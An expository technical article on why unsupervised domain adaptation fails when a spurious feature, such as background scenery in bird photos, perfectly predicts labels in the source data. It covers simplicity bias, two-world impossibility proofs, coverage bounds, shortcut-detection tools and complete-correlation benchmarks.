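# Why domain adaptation fails when a spurious feature perfectly predicts the label in the source data

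## Domain adaptation, spurious features and complete correlation

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with training a model on data from one setting (the source data) so that it works on data from another (the target data). The textbook case is a spam filter trained on one person's mail and used on someone else's. In unsupervised domain adaptation, only the source data are labelled, though target inputs may be plentiful.

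The baseline for every adaptation method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training, which picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on the labelled source examples. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. ERM ignores the target inputs, which does no harm if source and target data are similar. If they differ, adaptation needs an assumption that links them, and the most common is covariate shift. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, define it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of the label given the input stays fixed. In symbols, p_S(x) differs from p_T(x), but p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). For example, collapsed lungs may be rarer at another hospital, but a given chest X-ray is just as likely to show one.

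Covariate shift does not guarantee that the source covers the target. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and the source covers the target if its support includes every input in the target's support. Without coverage, the source data may contain no examples from some region where target inputs occur, even if the correct labelling rule is the same in both domains.

Most inputs have several features that predict the label. The core feature is the one the labeller had in mind, such as the type of bird in a photograph. A spurious feature, such as the scenery behind the bird, predicts the label in the source data but not reliably in the target. Conflict cases are examples in which the two features indicate different labels, such as a duck in a forest. The correlation is complete if the source data contain no labelled conflict cases. If they contain even a few, it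 is incomplete, and a classifier that relies on the scenery makes errors on them in training. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, express complete correlation as a correlation of exactly 1 between the features in the source and below 1 in the target. They call the share of conflict cases in the target data the mix rate, r.

### A four-cell example

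Suppose the task is to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Let c stand for the bird (1 for a waterbird, 0 for a landbird) and s for the background (1 for water, 0 for land). The true label is always c. The source data contain equal numbers of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and no other combinations. In the target data, either kind of bird can appear on either background.

| Bird c | Background s | True label | Share of source | Share of target | "Classify by bird" | "Classify by background" |
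|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

A rule's error is the total share of the cells it gets wrong. On the source, both rules have error 0. On the target, "classify by bird" still has error 0, while "classify by background" has error 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The last two rows are the conflict cases, so the mix rate r is 1/2 here. For any other mix rate, the background rule's target error would also equal r.

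The background rule is right on every matching photograph and wrong on every conflict case, so its error of one half is systematic, unlike that of random guessing. Held-out source photographs will not reveal this failure, however many are collected, because they come from the same two cells as the training set. The covariate shift assumption holds in this example because the label equals c in both domains, but the source does not cover the conflict cases that appear in the target. Unlabelled target photographs alone cannot show whether the label follows c or the background, as a short proof can establish.

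### Why ordinary training tends to settle on the background

The two rules fit the source data equally well, but a network has to extract c and s from pixels, and one is usually much easier to extract than the other. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler or more salient feature first, which is known as simplicity bias. Once that feature fits the labels, little training signal remains to teach the network anything else.

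The clearest demonstration is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which used images of a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small colour photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks trained on these images reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Scrambling the photographs across examples did not affect the predictions, but scrambling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of the same networks reached 95.4% on the car-or-truck task alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. Ensembles of independently trained networks did not help, because every member learned the same easy feature.

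Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. In their theorem, two coordinates each predict the label perfectly, but separating the classes takes one threshold on the first coordinate and two on the second. Training puts nearly all the weight on the first coordinate and leaves the weights on the second close to their starting values.

The network may not completely ignore the core feature internally. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph data, takes the top-ranked components of the trained networks as their most important features, and finds that the networks do generally learn the photograph, which is the core feature. The representation can therefore contain the core feature while the output depends on something else. This is little help to anyone using the output, but it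 matters for repairing the network.

Networks also prefer some cues over others outside the contrived pairing of digits and cars. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several cues all predicted the label perfectly, then tested on images where the cues predicted different labels. With simple coloured shapes, three quite different architectures all preferred colour over shape, scale and orientation, consistently across ten random starts. For two of the three, accuracy on every other cue fell to chance, which was one in three. On face images, the networks had a milder preference for ethnicity over gender and age, and no single cue dominated.

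Scenery is the easy feature partly because of its size. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They used synthetic images of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape predicted the label. A standard network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than birds. On composite bird photographs, Hermann and colleagues shrank the background, removed patches of it or removed its colour, and each change raised accuracy on the conflict cases.

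Theory also shows why it matters whether the correlation is complete. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network trained on data whose true label depends jointly on two input coordinates (the core signal), while a third coordinate (the shortcut) agrees with the label on all but a fraction λ of examples. They proved that standard training learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that its growth hinders learning of the core signal. If λ shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy on examples where the shortcut and label disagree goes to 0, even with enough data to learn the core signal if the shortcut were absent. They also report preliminary evidence that, when λ is held constant, the network eventually learns the core signal too, without forgetting the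 shortcut.

A compression argument gives the same picture in a form one can calculate with. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest total description of the labels: the bits needed to write down a rule, L, plus the extra bits needed to correct it, D per example, over N examples. Setting the totals for the two bird rules equal gives the point at which the bird rule becomes the cheaper one:

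N* = (L_bird − L_background) / (D_background − D_bird)

In a hypothetical example, the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than the background rule and makes no errors. If the background is misleading on 5% of source photographs, correcting the background rule takes about 0.29 bits per label, so the learner switches to the bird rule at roughly 3,500 photographs. If the background is misleading on only 0.1%, the learner switches at about 88,000. Under complete correlation there is nothing to correct, so the learner never switches, however large the source dataset. Real networks are not ideal compressors, but in tests on coloured digits, the model's predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones.

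ERM does not always learn the background rule. If the core feature is simpler, ERM will learn that instead, and the practitioner will never notice there was a problem. But this is luck, and the practitioner cannot tell from the source data which feature ERM learned.

### Chest drains: a real and incomplete case

Radiologists diagnose pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from chest X-rays. The common treatment is a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on later images. A drain in an image therefore means that someone has already found the disease, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain.

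*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, then marked the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflects patients who were already being treated, although untreated pneumothorax is the kind that can kill.

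However, the correlation is incomplete. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report drain counts for the same collection's test set. Among images with pneumothorax, 1,692 show a drain and 973 do not; among images without it, 10,494 show a drain and 12,437 do not. On these annotations, only 63% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain, so the shortcut looks much weaker than in the earlier audit. The counts for disease-free images may be unreliable because an automatic classifier produced them. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found that three marked as drain-free contained a drain. The gap between the two groups was also small in the newer model they tested, 0.840 against 0.812, but the different drain annotations make this hard to compare with the older result.

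Even so, labelled X-rays of untreated pneumothorax exist, and a developer who knows about the drains can find them and give them more weight. If the archive had held only treated patients and healthy people without tubes, it would have matched the bird example, and there would have been no such images to find.

### The standard methods and their usual assumption

Two families of methods dominate unsupervised domain adaptation. The first, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each source example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source, so that the weighted source average matches the target average. This requires coverage, which means that anything with positive probability in the target must also have positive probability in the source. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues,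 2026) states this condition explicitly.

Feature alignment instead trains the network so that its internal representation has the same distribution for source and target inputs, while a classifier on top of that representation still fits the source labels. A popular method trains a second network to tell source and target representations apart, and penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds.

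Research on spurious correlations has developed somewhat separately from domain adaptation, and most of it assumes that some labelled conflict cases exist. Daniels and colleagues describe the usual approach as reweighting or oversampling those cases. Much of the work tries to find them without group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, slightly alters the training inputs to a trained model and looks for predictions that change, since the model's fit to conflict cases is more fragile. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird photographs from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with true group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes a method that looks for examples far from the average of their class, such as a few purple circles in a class of mostly red ones. Both methods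 depend on the labelled data containing conflict cases, and under complete correlation there are none.

Fewer papers address the harder case of complete correlation. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) includes an experiment on celebrity faces in which hair colour and gender match perfectly in the source but not in the target. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) also ran experiments with complete correlations in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their running example has the same structure as the bird example. Cows always appear on grass and camels on sand in the source, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background are both perfect there, but they give different labels to a cow in the desert.

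## What labelled source data and unlabelled target data can and cannot determine

Even with unlimited labelled source photographs and unlimited unlabelled target photographs, a learner cannot tell whether the label depends on the bird or the background, because both possibilities produce the same data.

### Two worlds with identical data

As before, c(x) and s(x) stand for the bird and the background in photograph x, which always match in the source and differ on a share r of the target. Now imagine two worlds with the same photographs:

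- In world 1, the label of every photograph, source or target, is c(x).
- In world 2, the label of every photograph, source or target, is s(x).

The source inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do their labels, since c and s agree on every source input. The unlabelled target inputs also have the same distribution. A learner therefore receives the same data in either world and produces the same classifier, or the same distribution over classifiers if it uses random numbers. Covariate shift also holds in both worlds, because in each a single rule labels both domains.

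Now take any classifier h. On a conflict case, the two worlds assign opposite labels, so h is right in exactly one of them. On any other photograph, the worlds agree, so h is right in both or wrong in both. If e is the share of the target data made up of non-conflict photographs that h gets wrong, then

error in world 1 + error in world 2 = r + 2e ≥ r.

At least one of the two errors is therefore r/2 or more. The same holds for the average errors of a learner whose output depends on a random sample.

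ERM usually makes few errors on the non-conflict photographs, which look like the ones it was trained on. If it makes none, e is 0 and its errors in the two worlds sum to r, the minimum. If another method's error is then lower than ERM's by g in world 1, it must be higher than ERM's by at least g in world 2, because that method's two errors also sum to at least r.

Here are the errors of three ways of handling the conflict cases, all with e = 0:

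| Classifier | r = 1/2, world 1 | r = 1/2, world 2 | r = 1, world 1 | r = 1, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the bird | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the background | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin on conflict cases | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose ERM has learned the background rule and r is 1/2. A method that reduces the error in world 1 from 0.5 to 0.1 has an error of at least 0.4 in world 2, where ERM made no mistakes. With r = 1, every method's error averages at least 1/2 over the two worlds, so no method does better on average than random guessing.

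### What the proof leaves open

The claim that no method can improve on ERM here means only that, if ERM is already right on the non-conflict cases, any method with a lower error than ERM in one world must have a higher error than ERM in the other.

This result concerns the sum of the errors, not the larger of the two. Tossing a coin on conflict cases halves the worst-case error, from r to r/2, so it is better than ERM if only the worst case matters. But a learner can do this only if it can recognise conflict cases, which requires having extracted both features.

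The proviso also matters because real domains differ in many ways at once. Suppose the target photographs are darker than the source photographs, and ERM misclassifies a tenth of the non-conflict target photographs. With r = 1/2, e is 0.05 and ERM's errors in the two worlds sum to 0.6. An adaptation method that corrects for the lighting can reduce the sum to 0.5, raising accuracy by five percentage points in each world. This gain is consistent with the proof, and it is one reason why higher average accuracy on a benchmark is poor evidence that a method has dealt with the spurious feature.

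The proof treats the worlds symmetrically, but few people who collect bird photographs would consider them equally likely. If world 1 has probability π, the bird rule has an expected error of (1 − π)r and the background rule has an expected error of πr. For π = 0.9 and r = 1/2, these errors are 0.05 and 0.45. A method with a built-in preference for birds will do very well if that prior assumption is right, but its success will come from the assumption.

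Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, work out the general version. They put a prior over combinations of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule, update it on the observed data, and prove that the best learner gives each target input its most probable label. With unlimited data, the lowest achievable error is

1 − (average over target inputs of the highest label probability).

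In the two-world problem, the label probability is 1 for non-conflict photographs and the larger of π and 1 − π for conflict cases, so the formula gives r × min(π, 1 − π). The data are equally likely in both worlds, so updating on them leaves π unchanged, however many photographs there are. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify such a prior precisely, but even a rough one is enough here, because any π above one half favours the bird rule.

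### The quadrant example

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a geometric example of the case r = 1. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 if x₂ is positive. The source points fill the upper left and lower right quadrants evenly, and the target points fill the other two. Each candidate classifier compares one coordinate with a threshold.

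The printed example has slips in its signs and indices. It applies "predict 1 if the coordinate is positive" to both coordinates, but on x₁ that rule gets every source point wrong. The rule that fits the source is the reverse, "predict 1 if x₁ is negative". The corrected predictions are:

| Quadrant | Domain | True label | "x₂ is positive" | "x₁ is negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
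| Lower right | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Lower left | Target | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

Both rules have error 0 on the source, but on the target the first has error 0 and the second has error 1. Each coordinate taken alone is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both domains, so comparing the source and target distributions of the feature each rule uses does not distinguish the rules either.

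The example is about as favourable to feature alignment as it could be. Covariate shift holds, and one feature, x₂, predicts the label perfectly in both domains and has the same distribution in both. But if the label had depended on x₁ instead, the same would have been true of x₁. Johansson and colleagues conclude that even this strong assumption is insufficient for any method.

They generalise the point with a statement modelled on a lemma from causal inference. Suppose two hypotheses are both consistent with the labelled source distribution, the unlabelled target distribution and any other assumptions, but make different predictions on the target. Then the target labels are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can determine them.

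The statement also provides a test for any proposed assumption, which must rule out one of the two worlds to be useful. Assuming that the same rule labels both domains does not rule out either world, and neither does assuming that some simple feature predicts the label in both domains. Knowing how common each class is in the target sometimes does. If a survey found that 30% of the target birds are waterbirds, and half of the target photographs have water in the background, the label cannot be the background. In the four-cell example, both shares are one half, so knowing the class shares would not help.

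### Which standard assumptions are too weak

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved earlier, more general theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, which examines three common assumptions. The first is covariate shift. The second is that the source and target input distributions are similar, as measured by a class H of classifiers. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the distance between the distributions is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. The third is that at least one classifier in H has low error in both domains.

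| Assumptions | Enough for adaptation? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and similar inputs | No |
| Covariate shift and one classifier that is accurate in both domains | No |
| Similar inputs and one classifier that is accurate in both domains | Yes, and plain ERM is enough if H is not too complex |

The positive result comes from an earlier bound on target error. The two negative results hold for every algorithm that uses no target labels. In each case, there are source and target input distributions with the following property. For any learner and any sample size, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions but gives the learner, with probability at least 1/2, a target error of at least 1/2.

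Like the bird argument, the proofs use two possible labellers. In the simpler proof, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. One labeller assigns 1 to every even point and the other assigns 0. Threshold classifiers can barely tell the two sets of points apart, so the input distributions count as very similar. But the source labels give no information about the even points, and the learner's errors under the two labellers sum to 1.

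Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant in this setting, because it cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and is redundant when both hold. Covariate shift alone is therefore a weak justification for an adaptation method.

The bird problem belongs in the second row of the table. Let H contain the bird rule and the background rule. In each world, one of them makes no errors in either domain, so an accurate joint classifier exists. The similarity assumption fails because the two rules always agree on the source but disagree on a share r of the target, which makes the distance at least r.

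Shrinking H can reduce the distance to 0. For example, if H contains only the bird rule and its opposite, the two disagree on every photograph in both domains. The third row then applies in world 1, and ERM succeeds. It does not apply in world 2, because the best joint classifier in H has error r. The guarantee in world 1 depends on someone knowing to exclude the background rule from H.

### Coverage, and when unlabelled data are worth having

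In all these constructions, the target contains inputs that the source never produces. Coverage removes that obstacle, and how much it helps depends on its degree. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, uses the weight ratio C, which is the smallest value, over all target inputs, of an input's source probability divided by its target probability. If C is above 0 and the labelling rule is shared, every classifier satisfies

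target error ≤ source error / C.

Suppose the source in the bird example had 1% of its photographs in each conflict cell and 49% in each of the others, while the target still had 25% in each cell. Then C = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and the target error is at most 25 times the source error. The background rule reaches this limit, with 2% error on the source and 50% on the target. But a classifier with a source error of 0.1% can have at most 2.5% on the target, so a low enough source error now guarantees a low target error. Under complete correlation, C is 0 and the bound places no limit on the target error.

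Coverage alone does not always make learning practical. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove this for a problem that looks trivial. The source covers the target generously, with C at least 1/2, and the learner even knows that all target inputs have the same label. One relevant label would settle the matter. The catch is that the source may also contain inputs from outside the target, with the opposite label, and the learner has to find out which source examples belong to the target. To get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2, the labelled and unlabelled examples together must number at least

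√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs).

The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem, because without further structure the learner needs some input to appear in both samples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, with ε and δ both 0.1, this requires roughly 10¹¹⁸ examples.

Practical learning methods avoid such numbers by relying on the assumption that similar inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David gives a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification under this assumption, again with C above 0. The assumption helps little with the bird problem, because a landbird on water shares its background with a waterbird on water and its bird type with a landbird on land, and the assumption doesn't specify which similarity should determine the label.

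Ben-David and Urner also prove that unlabelled target data can help. In some settings where the learner has a small class of rules known to contain one that is perfect for the target, adding unlabelled target examples lets the learner use only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning requires.

Three points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, have labels 1, 0 and 1 and appear equally often in the source. The classifier must use a single threshold, so it can label at most two of them correctly. One threshold is perfect if the target contains only −1 and 0, and a different one is perfect if it contains only 0 and 1. Choosing between these thresholds requires the unlabelled target inputs as well as the labelled source data. Ben-David describes a similar case with half-spaces in a cube.

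In this example, the source data provides the label of every point, and the target inputs show which labels matter. In the bird problem, the target inputs show that conflict cases matter, but neither the source nor the target data includes labels for them.

### The set of near-optimal classifiers

The bird and background rules are not the only ones that fit the source. A classifier that uses only c and s has to assign 0 or 1 to each of four cells, so there are 16 in all. The source fixes its answer in two cells, which leaves four:

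| Classifier | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Error in world 1 | Error in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the bird | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Follow the background | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Predict 1 if either feature is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Predict 1 only if both features are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The errors are for r = 1/2, and each row sums to 1/2, as the proof requires.

Lee and colleagues formalise this as the ε-optimal set, which contains every classifier in the chosen class whose expected source loss is at most ε. ERM selects one classifier from this set. Lee and colleagues argue that, without further information, we should spread our beliefs across the whole set.

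For real images, the set of classifiers that fit the labelled source data is enormous, and most differences between them concern inputs that nobody will ever encounter. Lee and colleagues use unlabelled target data to make the set more manageable. They treat two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same predictions on every photograph in the target sample, so they only need to compare finite lists of predictions. There can still be many such lists. If 50 photographs in the sample are conflict cases, a class flexible enough to label each one separately can label them in 2⁵⁰ different ways. Considering only rules based on a few recognisable features reduces this number but adds an assumption.

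Unlabelled target data can still show where the candidates differ. If one has both the bird rule and the background rule, the share of target photographs on which they disagree equals r and can be measured without labels. A practitioner who finds r = 0.02 may reasonably accept the ambiguity. If r = 0.5, the choice of rule changes the prediction for half the photographs, and the practitioner knows which ones to ask an expert about. Methods that train several candidates at once rely on this disagreement. It does not show which candidate is right, however, because every candidate's predictions on the target sample are consistent with all the observed data.

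A learner could also decline to answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a recent approach called testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner must either output a classifier with low target error or reject the target sample. In the bird problem, a learner that meets this requirement has to reject unless r is small, because any classifier it output would have an error of at least r/2 in one of the worlds.

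### Assumptions that do break the tie

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also states that source data cannot guarantee low target error if the target contains a region that the source does not cover and the labels there are unconstrained. Labels can be constrained even when the domains do not overlap. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the source lies on a quarter of a circle, the target lies on the opposite quarter, and the true boundary is known to be a straight line through the centre. Any such line gives opposite points opposite labels, so the source labels determine every target label and the best learner makes no errors. If the target lies on a neighbouring quarter instead, the best learner's average error rises to 0.125.

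In another of their examples, the boundary always passes through the middle of the target data. The source labels show which label belongs on each side, the unlabelled target data show where the middle is, and the error is again 0. The target inputs help to determine the labels because the prior links the labelling rule to the position of the inputs. In the two bird worlds, the inputs are identical and no such link exists.

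A more realistic constraint appears in Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*. They study bird photographs in which one of the four cells, waterbirds on water, is absent from the source. They assume that the background is recorded for every photograph in both domains, and that photographs with a given label and background look the same in both domains. The target photographs on water are then a mixture of landbirds, whose appearance on water is known from the source, and something else. With only two classes, the remainder must be waterbirds. If b is the share of landbirds among the target's water photographs,

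P(waterbird | x, water) = 1 − b × p(x | landbird, water) / p_T(x | water).

Estimating b requires some kind of photograph that occurs among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. In the reported experiments, the method outperformed baselines that ignored the missing group.

Their proofs cover one missing cell, but the same subtraction works for the bird example, where two are missing, because each background has one known group and one unknown group. This does not contradict the two-world proof, since the stability assumption excludes world 2. In that world, photographs with a water background and the label "waterbird" would all show waterbirds in the source but a mixture of waterbirds and landbirds in the target, which violates the assumption. The method requires the user to specify which feature is the background. If the user specified bird type instead, the method would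 exclude world 1.

Extra source datasets can also reveal which features are spurious if those features relate to the label differently across datasets. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses training data from several environments, such as different photo archives, in a model where the environments differ only in this relationship. It proves that the features to keep cannot be identified if the relationship is the same in every environment. Ten archives in which every waterbird is on water are therefore no better than one, but adding a single archive with some labelled ducks in forests would end the perfect correlation.

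## How to detect a complete correlation and test a method against it

Accuracy on source data cannot reveal a complete correlation, so a practitioner has to look for it directly. This is easy if someone has recorded the spurious feature, and much harder if not.

### Tabulate labels against recorded attributes

To check whether a recorded attribute, such as the background, the hospital or the camera, predicts every label, one can count the labelled source examples in a table with one row per label and one column per attribute value. The correlation is complete if each column has only one non-empty cell. A single empty cell is not enough. If the source had no waterbirds on land but did have landbirds on water, a rule that predicts the label from the background would still misclassify those landbirds.

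Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds, the usual benchmark of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Its training set contains 4,795 photographs:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The correlation is strong but incomplete, because 240 photographs (5%) are conflict cases.

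Lee and colleagues list the same four counts in an appendix but appear to have swapped the two kinds of bird, giving 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 photographs, and that this group is 5% of all waterbirds. That implies about 1,120 waterbirds in total, which is consistent with 1,057 on water but not with 3,498. A dataset rebuilt from the appendix would be 77% waterbirds instead of 23%.

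The examples in a nearly empty cell are worth checking, because attribute records can be wrong, as they were for some of the chest drains. If every apparent conflict case is such an error, the correlation is complete.

Two attributes, such as the hospital and the type of scanner, can also predict the label together when neither does alone. A quick check is to train a small decision tree on the recorded attributes, without the images. If it predicts held-out source labels almost perfectly, one of the attributes, or a combination of them, can serve as a shortcut.

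### How much an empty cell proves

Conflict cases may exist in the source population but be too rare to appear in the sample. If their true share is q, the chance that n independent examples include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on q:

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The bound is about 0.06% for n = 4,795, but it is looser for a single class. If all 1,057 waterbirds in a sample are on water, up to 0.28% of waterbirds in the source population could be on land.

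The bound assumes random, independent examples, so it doesn't apply to a dataset from which someone has deliberately removed the conflict cases. Ten frames of the same duck are closer to one example than to ten, so when images come in batches, n should be the number of birds, patients or sites.

In practice, a conflict rate this low is hardly better than zero. Suppose 0.06% of source photographs are in the two conflict cells, split evenly between them, while the target has a quarter of its photographs in each cell. Target error can then be roughly 800 times source error, by the coverage bound given earlier. The background rule would misclassify 0.06% of the source photographs, which looks like ordinary label noise, and 50% of the target photographs.

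### Search for attributes that nobody recorded

Many shortcuts are missing from the records, and several research groups have built tools to find them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe one for text classifiers, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a test that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
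2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that occur unusually often with one label, provided the link recurs in a separate part of the data.
3. The tool takes texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the trained classifier still predicts the usual label too often.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some texts while keeping their meaning, and the tool measures how far the classifier's predictions move.

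Ten patterns passed the statistical tests on a large collection of sentence pairs. The edits confirmed that one standard language model relied on nine of them and another on six. One pattern with a strong statistical link to its label influenced neither model, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it.

Step 3 cannot work if every example follows the shortcut, because the pattern then never occurs with a different label. An optional filter in step 2 also discards patterns that cover nearly a whole class, on the assumption that they define the class. A perfect shortcut covers the whole class, so this filter would remove it.

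The rest of the procedure does not depend on natural conflict cases. A perfect shortcut would rank near the top of the statistical tests, and the edits in step 4 create the missing conflict cases. A user who suspects a complete correlation could therefore read the discarded patterns and send the suspicious ones straight to the editing step. But the core feature would rank just as high, so someone still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. The tool also cannot find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple test, such as topic or writing style.

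Other tools have a similar problem. SpurLens (2025), as Ravuru and Srivastava describe it, compares a model's accuracy on images where a cue is naturally present with its accuracy on images where the cue is absent. If every waterbird in the source data is on water, there are no images of waterbirds without water to use in that comparison. Some other tools look for patterns in a model's errors, but a model that has learned a perfect shortcut makes hardly any errors on source data.

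Two easier checks don't need conflict cases. The first is to cover the birds with plain black rectangles, since a bird-shaped mask could reveal the label, and train a second classifier on what is left. If its accuracy on held-out source photographs is close to 100%, the background is enough to predict the label. This doesn't show whether a particular network uses the background, but the second check, a heat map of the pixels that most influence a prediction, gives some indication. Lee and colleagues show heat maps for two classifiers that give the same answer on the same digit-and-photograph image. One map highlights mainly the digit and the other mainly the photograph.

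No search of the source data can produce a complete list of shortcuts. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the ACE paper, gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose every source image shows two digits, one above the other, and they are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each zero also predicts the label, so there are hundreds. Armstrong suggests checking which features no longer occur together in the unlabelled target data. The distinction between top and bottom matters if the target contains a zero above a one, while the distinction between left and right matters if it contains digits whose left and right halves don't match.

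A random sample of target inputs is therefore worth checking for combinations that never occur in the source. If 10% of target photographs are conflict cases, a sample of 60 has about a 0.2% chance of containing none. The person checking has to notice, without help from a formula, that a duck in a forest is unusual.

### How the benchmarks are built

Naturally occurring complete correlations are awkward to use for testing because nobody has labels for the conflict cases. Researchers instead take a dataset with all combinations of label and spurious feature and remove the conflict cases from the source data, or they build images from parts they control. The suffix "CC" stands for complete correlation.

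| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Labelled source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background | Landbirds on land, waterbirds on water |
| CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues | Four versions, such as open mouth | A different one in each, such as lipstick | The two majority groups in each version |
| CelebA-CC, Daniels and colleagues | Hair colour | Gender | Blond women, dark-haired men |
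| MultiNLI-CC-Binary | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | Contradictions with negation, other pairs without |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Car or truck | Handwritten digit | Zeros with cars, ones with trucks |

Sagawa and colleagues made the original Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, so the mix rate is 1/2. Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds-CC by dropping the 240 conflict cases from the training set, which leaves 4,555 photographs. They used the original validation photographs as unlabelled target data.

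CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with 40 recorded attributes. Two papers report scores on a task called CelebA-CC, but the scores are not comparable because the two versions of the task pair different attributes. Daniels and colleagues keep the original benchmark's pairing of hair colour and gender. Lee and colleagues use four other pairs: open mouth with lipstick, attractiveness with smiling, wavy hair with high cheekbones, and heavy makeup with big lips.

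Both papers also adapt MultiNLI, in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" or "never". Lee and colleagues keep all three labels, so the presence or absence of these words can at best separate contradictions from the rest. Daniels and colleagues merge the other two labels, which makes the correlation complete in the strict sense.

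The conflict cases in these datasets can be very unbalanced. At a mix rate of 1/2, half of the images in the CelebA-CC target data of Daniels and colleagues are conflict cases, but one kind makes up 49% of all images and the other only 1%. The rare kind must be blond men, who are also the smallest group in the original training data, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In the binary MultiNLI task, the split is 47% to 3%.

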